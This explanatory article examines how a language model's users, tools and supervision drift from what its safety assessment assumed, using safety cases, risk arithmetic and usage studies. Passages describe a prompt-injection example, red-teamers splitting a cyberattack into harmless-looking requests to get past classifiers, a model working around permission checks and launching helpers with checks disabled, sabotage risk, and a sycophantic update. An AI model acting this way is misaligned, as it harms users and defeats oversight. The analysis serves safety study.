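# How an AI model's users, integrations and tools move away from what its safety assessment assumed

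## What does a safety assessment assume about how a model will be used?

Before releasing a large language model, the developer carries out a safety assessment, the tests and reasoning it uses to judge whether the model is safe enough to release. In these tests, somebody plays the user, the model has certain tools or none, and a person or another program may or may not check what it does. After release, these conditions can move away from what the assessment assumed even if the model's weights, the numbers set during training that shape its behavior, stay the same. This is called context drift. For example, children may start using a chatbot intended for adults, or a company may give the model access to its customers' email.

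### The model, the system and the product

Strictly speaking, the model is the weights and the code that runs them. Developers seldom offer the model alone, and instead build a system around it. The system includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and tools, which are functions the model can call to read data, compute something or change something outside itself. The product is the app that people use, with its name, age limit and default settings. Other companies use the model through an API, which lets their own software send it text and get text back, and they supply much of the system themselves.

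The same model weights can be used in quite different systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations with identical weights. Fable is open to general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these areas, and only vetted people and organizations get direct access to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. A system can also include a second model. When a classifier blocks certain requests to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

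A model's safety results can differ sharply from those of the system built around it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside tests of several variants of a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The variants shared one checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, but had different safeguards. On a biology benchmark about evading screening, an early variant without the system-level classifiers rarely refused, while every variant with the full production safeguards always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused even with those classifiers off. Before that, the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests was accurate only for the system with its production safeguards.

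### System cards and safety cases

Developers publish their results in a system card, a document that describes a model's or product's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's is more than 200 pages long and includes evaluations of dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, and the behavior of agents (models that pursue a goal over many steps by calling tools). The evidence comes from automated tests, experts who try to draw harmful behavior out of the model, and trials of how much it helps people with dangerous tasks. The company also publishes risk reports, on a separate schedule, that cover all its models together. One reason it gives for revising its methods is that models "are deployed in more and different contexts."

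*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organized argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "in a given operational context." The practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older habit of simply following design rules. A safety case has an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which all of this holds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the case into claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a claim might be that the model cannot perform some harmful task, the evidence might be a set of test results, and the argument is the reason those results support the claim.

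Buhl and colleagues sketch a possible safety case for an AI model. Its objective is to keep the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope specifies that anyone with a free account can reach the model through an API and that an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The safety case assumes a buffer for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding, the software that people build around a model to make it more capable. Once the buffer is used up, the developer has to prepare a new safety case, even if the model has not been retrained.

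The claim in a safety assessment generally has the form "if assumptions A₁, A₂, … Aₙ hold, then the risk R stays at or below a threshold R*." Without the assumptions, the claim would have to cover every possible user and tool, and no finite set of tests could support it. If one of the assumptions fails, the risk may still be low, but the claim is no longer supported, and somebody has to look again at who is exposed to what before anyone can say how the risk has changed.

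Most system cards don't state their assumptions this explicitly, so readers have to infer many of them from remarks about who may use a product or how a test was run. A safety case can also be unsound. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases can give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

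### Five parts of the deployment context

The deployment context consists of the users, the uses, the product, the tools and their permissions, and the supervision. Each part involves assumptions of use, which must be true for the safety claim to hold. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to record these assumptions. Developers state some and leave others unstated, and the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has examples of both.

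Anthropic's assessment states who it assumes will use the model. Only people aged 18 or over may use claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, and business customers who serve minors must follow additional safeguards. The child safety findings that Anthropic discusses concern requests about sexual abuse, grooming and child marriage, so they give little evidence about how the model talks with a thirteen-year-old. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate evaluation for users under 18.

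Anthropic's card states that Claude is no substitute for medical care and is not intended to diagnose or treat any condition. This declares a purpose but does not stop anyone from describing a rash and asking what it is. The same card has a section of healthcare benchmarks, so the company clearly expects health questions. Anthropic also trains its models to point people in distress toward helplines, professionals, friends or family. The value of that advice depends on the unstated assumption that the person can reach at least one of them.

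The clearest measurement in the card compares the same model with and without the claude.ai system prompt. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, policy experts specify a user's persona, aims and tactics, another Claude model plays that user, and a grader applies a rubric to the whole conversation. On suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations (give or take 14 points) on the API with no system prompt, and in 94% (give or take 7) with the claude.ai prompt. Experts designed these conversations to be difficult, so the results don't estimate how often real users get a bad answer, and both runs left out further safeguards that the company normally adds. The gap also varies by subject. On election integrity the two settings scored 90% and 88%, a difference well within the margin of error. For self-harm, though, relying on the 94% figure means assuming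 that the product has instructions like those on claude.ai, and Anthropic only "encourages" other developers to apply comparable safeguards where their users may be in distress.

Tools expose a model to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read. An email might contain invisible text telling the agent to forward a month of private messages. Anthropic measured how often such attacks succeed in four environments: coding, tool use, control of a computer's graphical interface, and web browsing. Applying those results to a deployed model assumes that the tools people later connect resemble the tested ones. Even among the tested environments, which one was more vulnerable depended on the attacker. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 4.1% of computer-control cases and 0.3% of coding cases. Against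 Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, a program that had trained on the test scenarios, the order was reversed, with 9.26% of coding attempts and 0.07% of computer-control attempts succeeding. All the successes in that coding test came on requests that the older fallback model had answered. A single figure for "resistance to prompt injection" would hide both the reversal and the fallback model's role.

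Supervision covers who or what checks an agent's actions. It is closely tied to permissions, which determine what the agent may do without asking a person first. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the default is now "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The safety claim then depends on the classifier catching what a person would have caught, and on the checks staying in place. During internal use, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around broken permission checks and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with the checks disabled. Together these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. OpenAI relies on another layer of supervision. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools in external deployment.

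### How context drift differs from other kinds of drift

Statisticians and machine-learning engineers already use "drift" for two related problems. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict which borrowers will default. If younger people start applying for loans, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, which is called data drift. If a recession makes people with the same income and debts more likely to default, the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(y | x), changes, which is called concept drift. Both are changes relative to the model's training data, and the usual worry is that the model will become less accurate.

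Context drift is change from what the safety assessment assumed, and the concern is harm. It can overlap with data drift, since new kinds of users bring new kinds of prompts, and an engineer might first notice the change as data drift. But an agent that gains permission to delete files without asking may keep receiving the same prompts, with the same correct answers, even though its mistakes can now do more harm.

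The definition excludes fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, and learning during deployment, because both change the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant whose weights update each time a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. After six months, its users have a different model from the one the evaluators tested. Present-day chatbots have fixed weights between releases. When one recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, it looks up the information without changing its weights. Adding such a memory to a product would therefore count as a change of context.

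The self-harm scores of 60% and 94% came from one fixed model, and a developer who took the 94% as a description of the weights would badly misjudge an app built on the bare API. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore makes too strong a claim about safety when it concludes from the fixed weights that an evaluation of today's models "remains valid until the next discrete update." The model itself does stay the same until then, and the piece is mainly a warning about continual learning.

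Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build on a model that somebody else maintains, and that the supplier may update it outside their control. Such an update is a change of model rather than context drift, though it may look like any other shift in conditions to the company whose product it changes.

### Three test cases

Before launch, Anthropic added language to the claude.ai system prompt that steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective, and it ran its tests with a near-final version of that prompt. The change was part of the assessment, so it was not drift. If another company builds a companionship app on the same model with its own prompt, and relies on the claude.ai scores as evidence of safety, the context has drifted. This is true even if the new prompt is more protective than the old one, because drift, on this definition, can lower risk as well as raise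 it.

A new age group can start using a model while the weights, the prompt and the screen stay the same. A fifteen-year-old on claude.ai is outside the stated conditions. On ChatGPT, whether a fifteen-year-old is an expected user depends on how the system classifies them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, people who give their age as 13 to 17, or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18, automatically get a separate teen product. A fifteen-year-old is an expected user of that product. If the software mistakes a fifteen-year-old for an adult, they get the adult product, and the assumption that fails is that the age estimate is accurate.

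The browser tool is the hardest of the three, because Anthropic did test browsing. Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot on Claude and assesses it while it answers only from a fixed set of help pages. If the shop then lets the chatbot open web pages, strangers can write text that the model will read. This is clearly context drift from the shop's own assessment, but it may not be drift from Anthropic's, provided the shop's setup resembles the one Anthropic tested, including the probes that inspect incoming content for hidden instructions. Whether a context has drifted therefore depends on which assessment it is compared with.

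### Approved operating conditions

Other fields define such limits more precisely. Engineers of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the roads, speeds, weather and times of day they designed an automated driving system to handle. Regulators can define approvals in the same terms. In September 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles authorized Cruise to run a commercial service on designated San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. The approval did not cover a trip at noon, even if the car could have driven it safely. These limits are easy to check because a car has a clock, a map and a speedometer, and engineers can program it to pull over safely before it leaves its domain.

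A general-purpose model has no equally narrow limits, partly because developers are selling its breadth. Buhl and colleagues expect that the relevant context for such a model will often be many people using it in open-ended ways, and they do not think a safety case must name a single use. Another reason is technical. Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft and nuclear plants, which engineers build to a specification, with AI models, whose capabilities developers discover after training. A developer that did not design each ability cannot easily list the conditions the model was designed for.

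Developers set some boundaries on use through age limits, usage policies, vetted access and classifiers. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 are perhaps the closest of these to an automatic stop when a model is used outside its intended conditions, since they block certain requests or hand them to an older model. But they draw the line by subject matter, and Anthropic accepts that they block some harmless work in exchange for a wider safety margin. They also work only from text, which is a poor guide to a user's purpose. Testers from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get working cyberattacks out of Fable 5.1. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions the testers instead split the job into small requests that were each defensive or educational and within policy. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, with a weaker model supplying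 the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, so the harm may have been slight. Still, nothing in the requests would have shown Fable 5.1 that it was outside its intended use.

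## How can a safety claim become false when the model has not changed?

A claim that a model's risk stays below some threshold is usually about the average risk across its uses. The same model does more harm to some people and on some subjects than others, so the average depends on how much of its use involves each. If riskier use grows faster than the rest, the average can rise above the threshold even though the model's weights haven't changed.

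### Average risk as a weighted sum

Divide all conversations into groups by user and use, for example adults asking for recipes, or people in debt asking about loans. Let w be a group's share of all conversations and h its harm rate, meaning the number of harms per million conversations. With k groups, the average risk is

R = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

and the shares add up to one. The table works this out for two groups. The figures are invented and serve only as an illustration.

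| | Harms per million | Share before | Share after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 98% | 90% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Group B | 50 | 2% | 10% | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Average risk | | | | 1.98 | 5.90 |

The average rate of harm roughly triples, although a conversation in group B is as risky as before. A developer's promise of fewer than 3 harms per million would have been true before the change but false after it. Group B already accounted for half of the harm when it held 2% of the conversations, but a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have included only about 20 from it.

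Harm rates can change too. With fixed weights, this happens when the product, the tools, the supervision or people's own circumstances change. If w′ and h′ are the new values, the total change in risk is

ΔR = Σ (w′ − w)h + Σ w′(h′ − h)

where the part with (w′ − w) is the change of mix and the part with (h′ − h) is the change within groups. Suppose group B grows to 10% and its harm rate also doubles to 100, perhaps because a new button lets people act on the model's advice immediately. The average is now 10.9, a rise of 8.92. The change of mix accounts for 3.92 of this and the change within groups for 5. The split depends on a convention, because the formula multiplies the changes in harm rates by the new shares. With the old shares, the change within groups would come to only 1, and the change of mix to 7.92. The 4 that moves from one side to the other exists because the group that grew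 also became riskier.

An average can even fall while some people's risk rises. If group B's harm rate doubles to 100 but its share drops to 0.9%, the average falls from 1.98 to 1.89. This makes a single trend line hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic found that a rising share of conversations could disempower the user, such as by making their beliefs less accurate. Different users, different uses or newer models could each produce such a rise.

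The amount of use also matters. At 1.98 harms per million conversations, a billion conversations produce 1,980 harms and two billion produce 3,960. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched sets a limit on the yearly probability of a catastrophe from the whole system, so enough growth in use could push the probability over that limit even if the mix and the harm rates stayed constant.

### Evidence that the same answer is riskier for some users

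All of this assumes that harm rates differ between groups. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) looked for such differences in advice on health and personal finance. It tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that anyone might ask, derived from Reddit posts. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a client with a particular profile.

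The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. This drop occurred with all three models and in both health and finance. For users of medium vulnerability, the health answers lost about a point and the financial answers stayed roughly level. For users of low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 to 6, so the generic score slightly understated how safe they were.

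These scores are one model's judgments about imaginary people, not counts of actual injuries. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge against human experts on a large scale, and they trust the direction of the effect more than its size. A score of 3 or 5 therefore can't be used as a harm rate in the formula. The study still makes it hard to believe that one rate fits everybody.

### What testing can say about a new group

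Suppose a new group arrives and makes up 5% of conversations. How much could it add to the risk? If each of its conversations goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

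After 300 tests without a failure, the group's harm rate could still be as high as 1%. With a 5% share, the group would raise the upper limit on average risk by as much as 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 500 per million. The average in the worked example was 5.9 per million. With no tests, the rule gives no limit, and the group could in principle add its entire share, 50,000 per million. These are upper limits, and the true rate may well be close to zero, but the developer can no longer say that testing has shown the risk to be low.

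Lowering the limit takes many tests. The developer would need 150,000 clean tests to show that this group adds less than 1 harm per million. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) mention one unsafe failure per million operations as a possible target in traditional safety engineering. Establishing that by testing alone would take three million clean tests. Tests in which attackers get past an AI model's safeguards tens of percent of the time look very bad by that standard. McDermid and colleagues, who are safety engineers at the University of York, decline to call the risk unacceptable on that basis, because it depends on the context of use.

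Tests of language models also often break the rule's conditions. The tests must be independent, and 300 rewordings of one question count as far fewer than 300 independent tests. The conversations must resemble those the group will really have. Developers often choose difficult cases instead. A clean record on those supports an everyday failure rate below 3/n, but nobody can say how far below without knowing how often such cases arise. Finally, the grader must recognize a failure. A grader who knew nothing about the users in Kempermann and colleagues' study would have passed answers that were unsafe for some of them, and the clean record would have been wrong.

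Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out a group of this kind because it did not consider the company's human feedback platforms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. In August, Anthropic corrected the rating it had given in February from "very low" to "low". The contractors were already there when the company wrote its assessment, so the assumption was false from the start and did not become false through context drift.

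Anthropic later had a model screen every message the contractors had sent. After excluding transcripts from the company's own teams and from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior, staff read the remaining 62 flagged transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. One person's exchanges aren't independent of each other, so applying the rule of three to people rather than to exchanges is safer. Zero cases among 50,000 people gives an upper limit of about 60 per million, provided the screening missed nothing. That limit applies only to the people who took the job during those months. Anthropic thinks that someone who wanted to misuse the models could probably have got hired.

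### Tools multiply the harm from a bad output

When a model can act, its harm rate depends on more than what it writes. The expected harm from one output is

q × u × s

where q is the chance that the output is bad, u is the chance that a bad output takes effect unchecked, and s is the severity of the result. For example, suppose that one in 10,000 of a coding agent's commands would delete something it shouldn't. A programmer reads each command before it runs and catches nine out of ten of these, and the files are easy to restore, at a cost of $100. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 0.1 × $100, or a tenth of a cent per command. If the company now lets the agent run commands without approval, on a database that costs $10,000 to repair, the expected loss is 0.0001 × 1 × $10,000, or $1 per command. It is a thousand times as high, and the model makes mistakes at the same rate as before. These figures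 are invented too.

In practice, q often changes too, for example when an agent starts reading web pages and is exposed to prompt injection. The three factors can also change together, for instance if people read commands less carefully once the agent has a good record.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes a similar connection for sabotage, in which a model tampers with an organization's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic would consider this very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did such work with very little oversight. The comparison changes both capability and supervision, so it doesn't isolate the effect of supervision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines one of its risk thresholds partly by how a model is used.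 The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model with some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge could cross it because an organization gave the model more access.

TheZvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a newsletter review of the company's August report, notes that Anthropic similarly factors risks from misaligned models into the probability of an occurrence, the expected harm if it happens, and the fraction that safeguards leave unmitigated. The review calls this an accounting identity, which is fine "if you could measure these things." The same caveat applies to q, u and s, because multiplying them doesn't supply their values. They are useful for identifying which factor a new tool or permission has changed, and therefore which old test result no longer applies.

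### Is safety a property of the model?

If risk depends this much on users and tools, it may be a mistake to call a model safe or unsafe at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay they published in their newsletter in 2024. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Whether an output causes harm often depends on facts outside it, such as what someone does with it.
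2. The model often has no access to those facts, and a person who means harm can withhold them.
3. A model that cannot tell a harmful use from a harmless one has to treat them alike, by helping with both or refusing both.
4. Refusing both costs too much when the harmless use is common and valuable.
5. Therefore, changes to the model alone cannot prevent such misuse, and nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe before specifying a context.

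Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model isn't shown. To refuse to write any phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Disinformation can work the same way, since the people running a campaign can ask the model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context themselves. The tests in which Trajectory Labs split a cyberattack into innocent-looking requests to Fable 5.1 are good evidence for the second step.

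The fourth step is the weakest, because refusing a whole category of requests blocks far more legitimate use in some areas than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images of people who had not consented as an exception to their argument, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone consented. They still think refusing all nude images is a worthwhile tradeoff, and many developers make it. The tradeoff is harder in biology, where the essay argues that guaranteeing a model never helps a bioterrorist would require it to refuse all bioengineering. Anthropic has accepted part of that loss with the classifiers on Fable 5.1, which don't block the whole field. Sexual images of children are a true exception, because they are harmful in any context and so the first step fails.

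Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse. They set aside bad medical and legal advice, where they say studying models makes sense. But context seems to matter for advice too, even though a person who wants help has no reason to hide the relevant facts. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five details about the user to each question, choosing them either by what users said they would reveal or by what professionals thought mattered for safety. Neither set of details fully closed the gap between the generic scores and the scores for particular users.

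Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to put safeguards in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings. This is a sensible position on where to intervene, and it is fairly close to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't think training models to refuse is useless. It doesn't settle whether tests of a model can support a claim about untested contexts.

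### Testing a model at its strongest

A safety claim can stay true when the mix of users changes if the tester finds the worst case. Suppose that no group of users, in any product, could have a harm rate above some number B. A claim that the average harm rate is at most B would then hold for any mix of users, because a weighted average is never larger than its largest component.

To assess the risk of misuse, developers remove a model's safeguards and measure the most it can do. If that isn't enough to cause the harm, a cleverly worded prompt or carelessly designed product won't make it enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this argument an inability safety case.

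In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how dangerous an attacker could make OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download and retrain. They retrained a copy themselves, which changed the copy's weights, but they did so to measure the risk from the released model. First they rewarded the copy for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. Then they trained it to use a web browser on biology problems and a terminal on hacking challenges. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

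On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the human experts. The zero reflected the model's safeguards and did not show how capable the model could be. But overall, the copy performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level, and it did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

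This is the best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, and it largely works for misuse. The danger of misuse grows with the model's ability, so the strongest version of the model is the worst case, whoever is using it. A developer with such a result would not have to repeat the test just because a million new people had signed up. But the bound covers only the tested harms. Wallace and colleagues tested for biology and cybersecurity risks, and left out self-improvement because they thought the model was not close to a high level of capability there.

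The same answer about debt can be fine for one person and harmful for another, and giving it takes no special capability. Training the model to be as strong as possible therefore doesn't help the developer measure the risk to vulnerable users. A bound based on the most vulnerable user would be too high to support a useful claim, because almost any advice could hurt somebody. The developer needs to know what share of users are vulnerable and how often the model's answers harm them.

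A tester can only try the best tools available at the time, so the bound also fails for tools that don't exist yet. Wallace and colleagues trained with a browser because earlier work had found that browsing substantially improved results on biology tests. A ceiling measured without a browser would have been too low, and a better tool next year could make theirs too low as well. This is why Buhl and colleagues' safety case includes a buffer that runs out. More fundamentally, McDermid and colleagues find it unclear how strong an inability argument can be when nobody fully understands how the model works.

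Sometimes the test finds that the model could cause the harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) says that as models approach dangerous capabilities, their safeguards may become "load bearing." The safety claim then depends on classifiers, monitoring and access controls, which must be present wherever people use the model. Anthropic had already reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in its February report. The missing classifiers on the contractor platforms mattered because the company could no longer rely on its models being too weak to cause the harm.

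### Moving a component to a new setting

Engineers face a similar problem whenever they reuse a part. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. Some standards allow engineers to analyze a part without knowing where it will be used, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric car motor. A car might have one motor on the rear axle, one at each rear wheel, or one at the back and two at the front. The analysis has to cover every arrangement, and a general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

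In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues at York propose a way to avoid redoing a whole safety case after each change. They keep the parts that the change doesn't affect and reassess the others. They focus mostly on models that engineers retrain, but their first step applies equally to a fixed model. They identify which assumptions about the system and its environment each part of the safety case depends on.

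One of their examples is an image classifier with an accuracy of 0.87, in a vehicle that encounters the relevant object about once every 10 hours. The classifier therefore makes an error about once every 77 hours. If the vehicle moves to a place where it encounters the object every hour, the classifier makes an error about once every 8 hours. If the objects look the same, the evidence for the accuracy still holds, but the engineers have to argue again that the error rate is acceptable. In another example, a speech recognizer was trained only on adult voices. If children start using it, the accuracy figure no longer applies.

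The same approach works for a language model. Suppose a company's assistant drafts emails for its staff, and a clinic wants to use it to handle patients' appointments, with permission to change the calendar. The measured upper limit on the model's ability to help with biological weapons still applies, as long as the calendar and the clinic's other software add nothing to that ability. But the clinic can't rely on refusal rates measured under the old system prompt, so it needs new evidence about how the model responds to patients, some of whom will describe symptoms when they ask for an appointment. It also needs to estimate how often a wrong booking would go unnoticed and how much a missed appointment could harm a patient.

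Instead of changing the model, it may be better to add operating restrictions and narrow the safety case to match, as Picardi and colleagues suggest. The clinic could have a receptionist confirm each change the assistant proposes, which makes an error less likely to take effect, provided the receptionist actually checks. Picardi and colleagues leave such assessments to human judgment and acknowledge that no guidance yet exists on when to collect more data and when to narrow the scope instead.

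## How have adult users and their uses changed since release?

To work out the average risk of a chatbot, a developer needs to know who uses it and for what. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed public evidence on ChatGPT's adult users. It covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Many of the researchers work at OpenAI, which gave them access to its data.

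### The ChatGPT usage study

The team studied what people used ChatGPT for by randomly sampling messages sent on the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations, while Harvard puts it at about 1.1 million. Software sorted the messages into categories, so no researcher had to read them. The sample left out people under 18. It also left out business accounts, so it understates how much people use ChatGPT at work.

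OpenAI doesn't ask users for their gender, so the researchers estimated it from first names. In the first few months, around 80% of weekly users had typically masculine names. By January 2024, 37% of users with a classifiable name had a typically feminine one, and by July 2025, 52% did. By May 2025, adoption was also growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though a high growth rate is easier to reach from a small base.

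The uses changed just as quickly. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, according to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economics blog's review of the study. Work messages also grew 3.4-fold over the year, but other messages grew about eightfold.

Most non-work messages are harmless. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. A request for a recipe is no riskier than a request for a sales email, so the rise in the non-work share of messages from 53% to 73% doesn't show that ChatGPT became more dangerous, only that a description of typical use can be badly out of date after a year.

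### New users or new habits?

Non-work use grew mainly because existing users changed their habits, not because newcomers cared less about work. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users into cohorts by when they had signed up, and found that more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use took place within cohorts. Later cohorts sent a somewhat larger share of non-work messages, but the differences were small, and such messages were the majority in every cohort.

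A developer can't detect a change of use just by watching who signs up. Somebody who joined in 2023 for help with spreadsheets may be asking about a divorce in 2025, with the same account, age and country. This changes the mix of uses even though nobody new has joined. A study of the first users would therefore be out of date even for those same people.

A cohort's makeup changes, however, as some people leave and others send far more messages than before. OpenAI also released new models and added image generation during this period, and people may have found new uses because ChatGPT had become better at them. Only some of the change in use that the study measures is therefore context drift in the strict sense.

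Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Learning curves* report (2026), which compared a million conversations from February with a sample from November. Anthropic attributes this partly to an influx of casual users and partly to a fall in coursework, from 19% to 12%, when students in some countries were on winter break. Excluding coursework, personal use still rose from 43% to 48% of the remaining conversations.

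Among Claude's newest users, 44% of conversations were personal, compared with 38% among people who had signed up a year earlier. Claude's longer-standing users do more work, whereas ChatGPT users moved toward personal use over time. But the Claude figures compare different people at the same time, and they leave out those who signed up a year ago and then left. Newcomers are unlikely to explain the whole increase in personal use on Claude. Replacing every year-old account with a new one would raise personal use by only 6 points, and the actual rise was 7.

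The mix even changes within a week. In a later report in the same series, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of its chat products rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support and medical information. A developer that drew its tests only from weekday conversations would include too few of these requests.

### Use in 2026

ChatGPT's users have kept becoming more varied. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that there are now more than 1 billion of them, and that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. A safety assessment that tested only in English would give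 no direct evidence about how the model answers most active users.

The same analysis, which again excludes minors, found that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence of changing habits than it sounds, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, a total that cannot fall.

The economist David Deming, who worked on the ChatGPT study, points out that company records also reveal little about users' demographics or about people who switch between chatbots. This is a particular problem in poorer countries, where use is growing fastest. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same main title, recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who agreed to share their complete ChatGPT histories. Participants came from a website for paid online tasks,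 and two thirds were men, so the results describe digitally skilled gig workers, not whole countries.

Independent surveys include people who are missing from company data. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. In it, 44% said they use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. One in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support. Among those under 30, the share was one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. In a survey by the health research organization KFF, reported by the polling firm SSRS, 16% of US adults had used AI in the past year for information or advice about mental health.

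One in ten adults uses chatbots for emotional support, but only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. These figures are compatible because the surveys count people and the usage study counts messages. Someone who sends 1,000 messages a year, ten of them about loneliness, is included in the survey figure even though those ten are only 1% of their messages. A use can therefore look negligible in a developer's logs and still matter to a large share of the developer's users.

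### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. The update changed the model's weights, so the flattery wasn't itself context drift. But people had already begun asking ChatGPT for personal advice, and the OpenAI tests that might have stopped the update didn't reflect this use.

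According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added training reward for answers like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

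*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI internally called the version it chose HH. Together, the two accounts show what each check found before launch.

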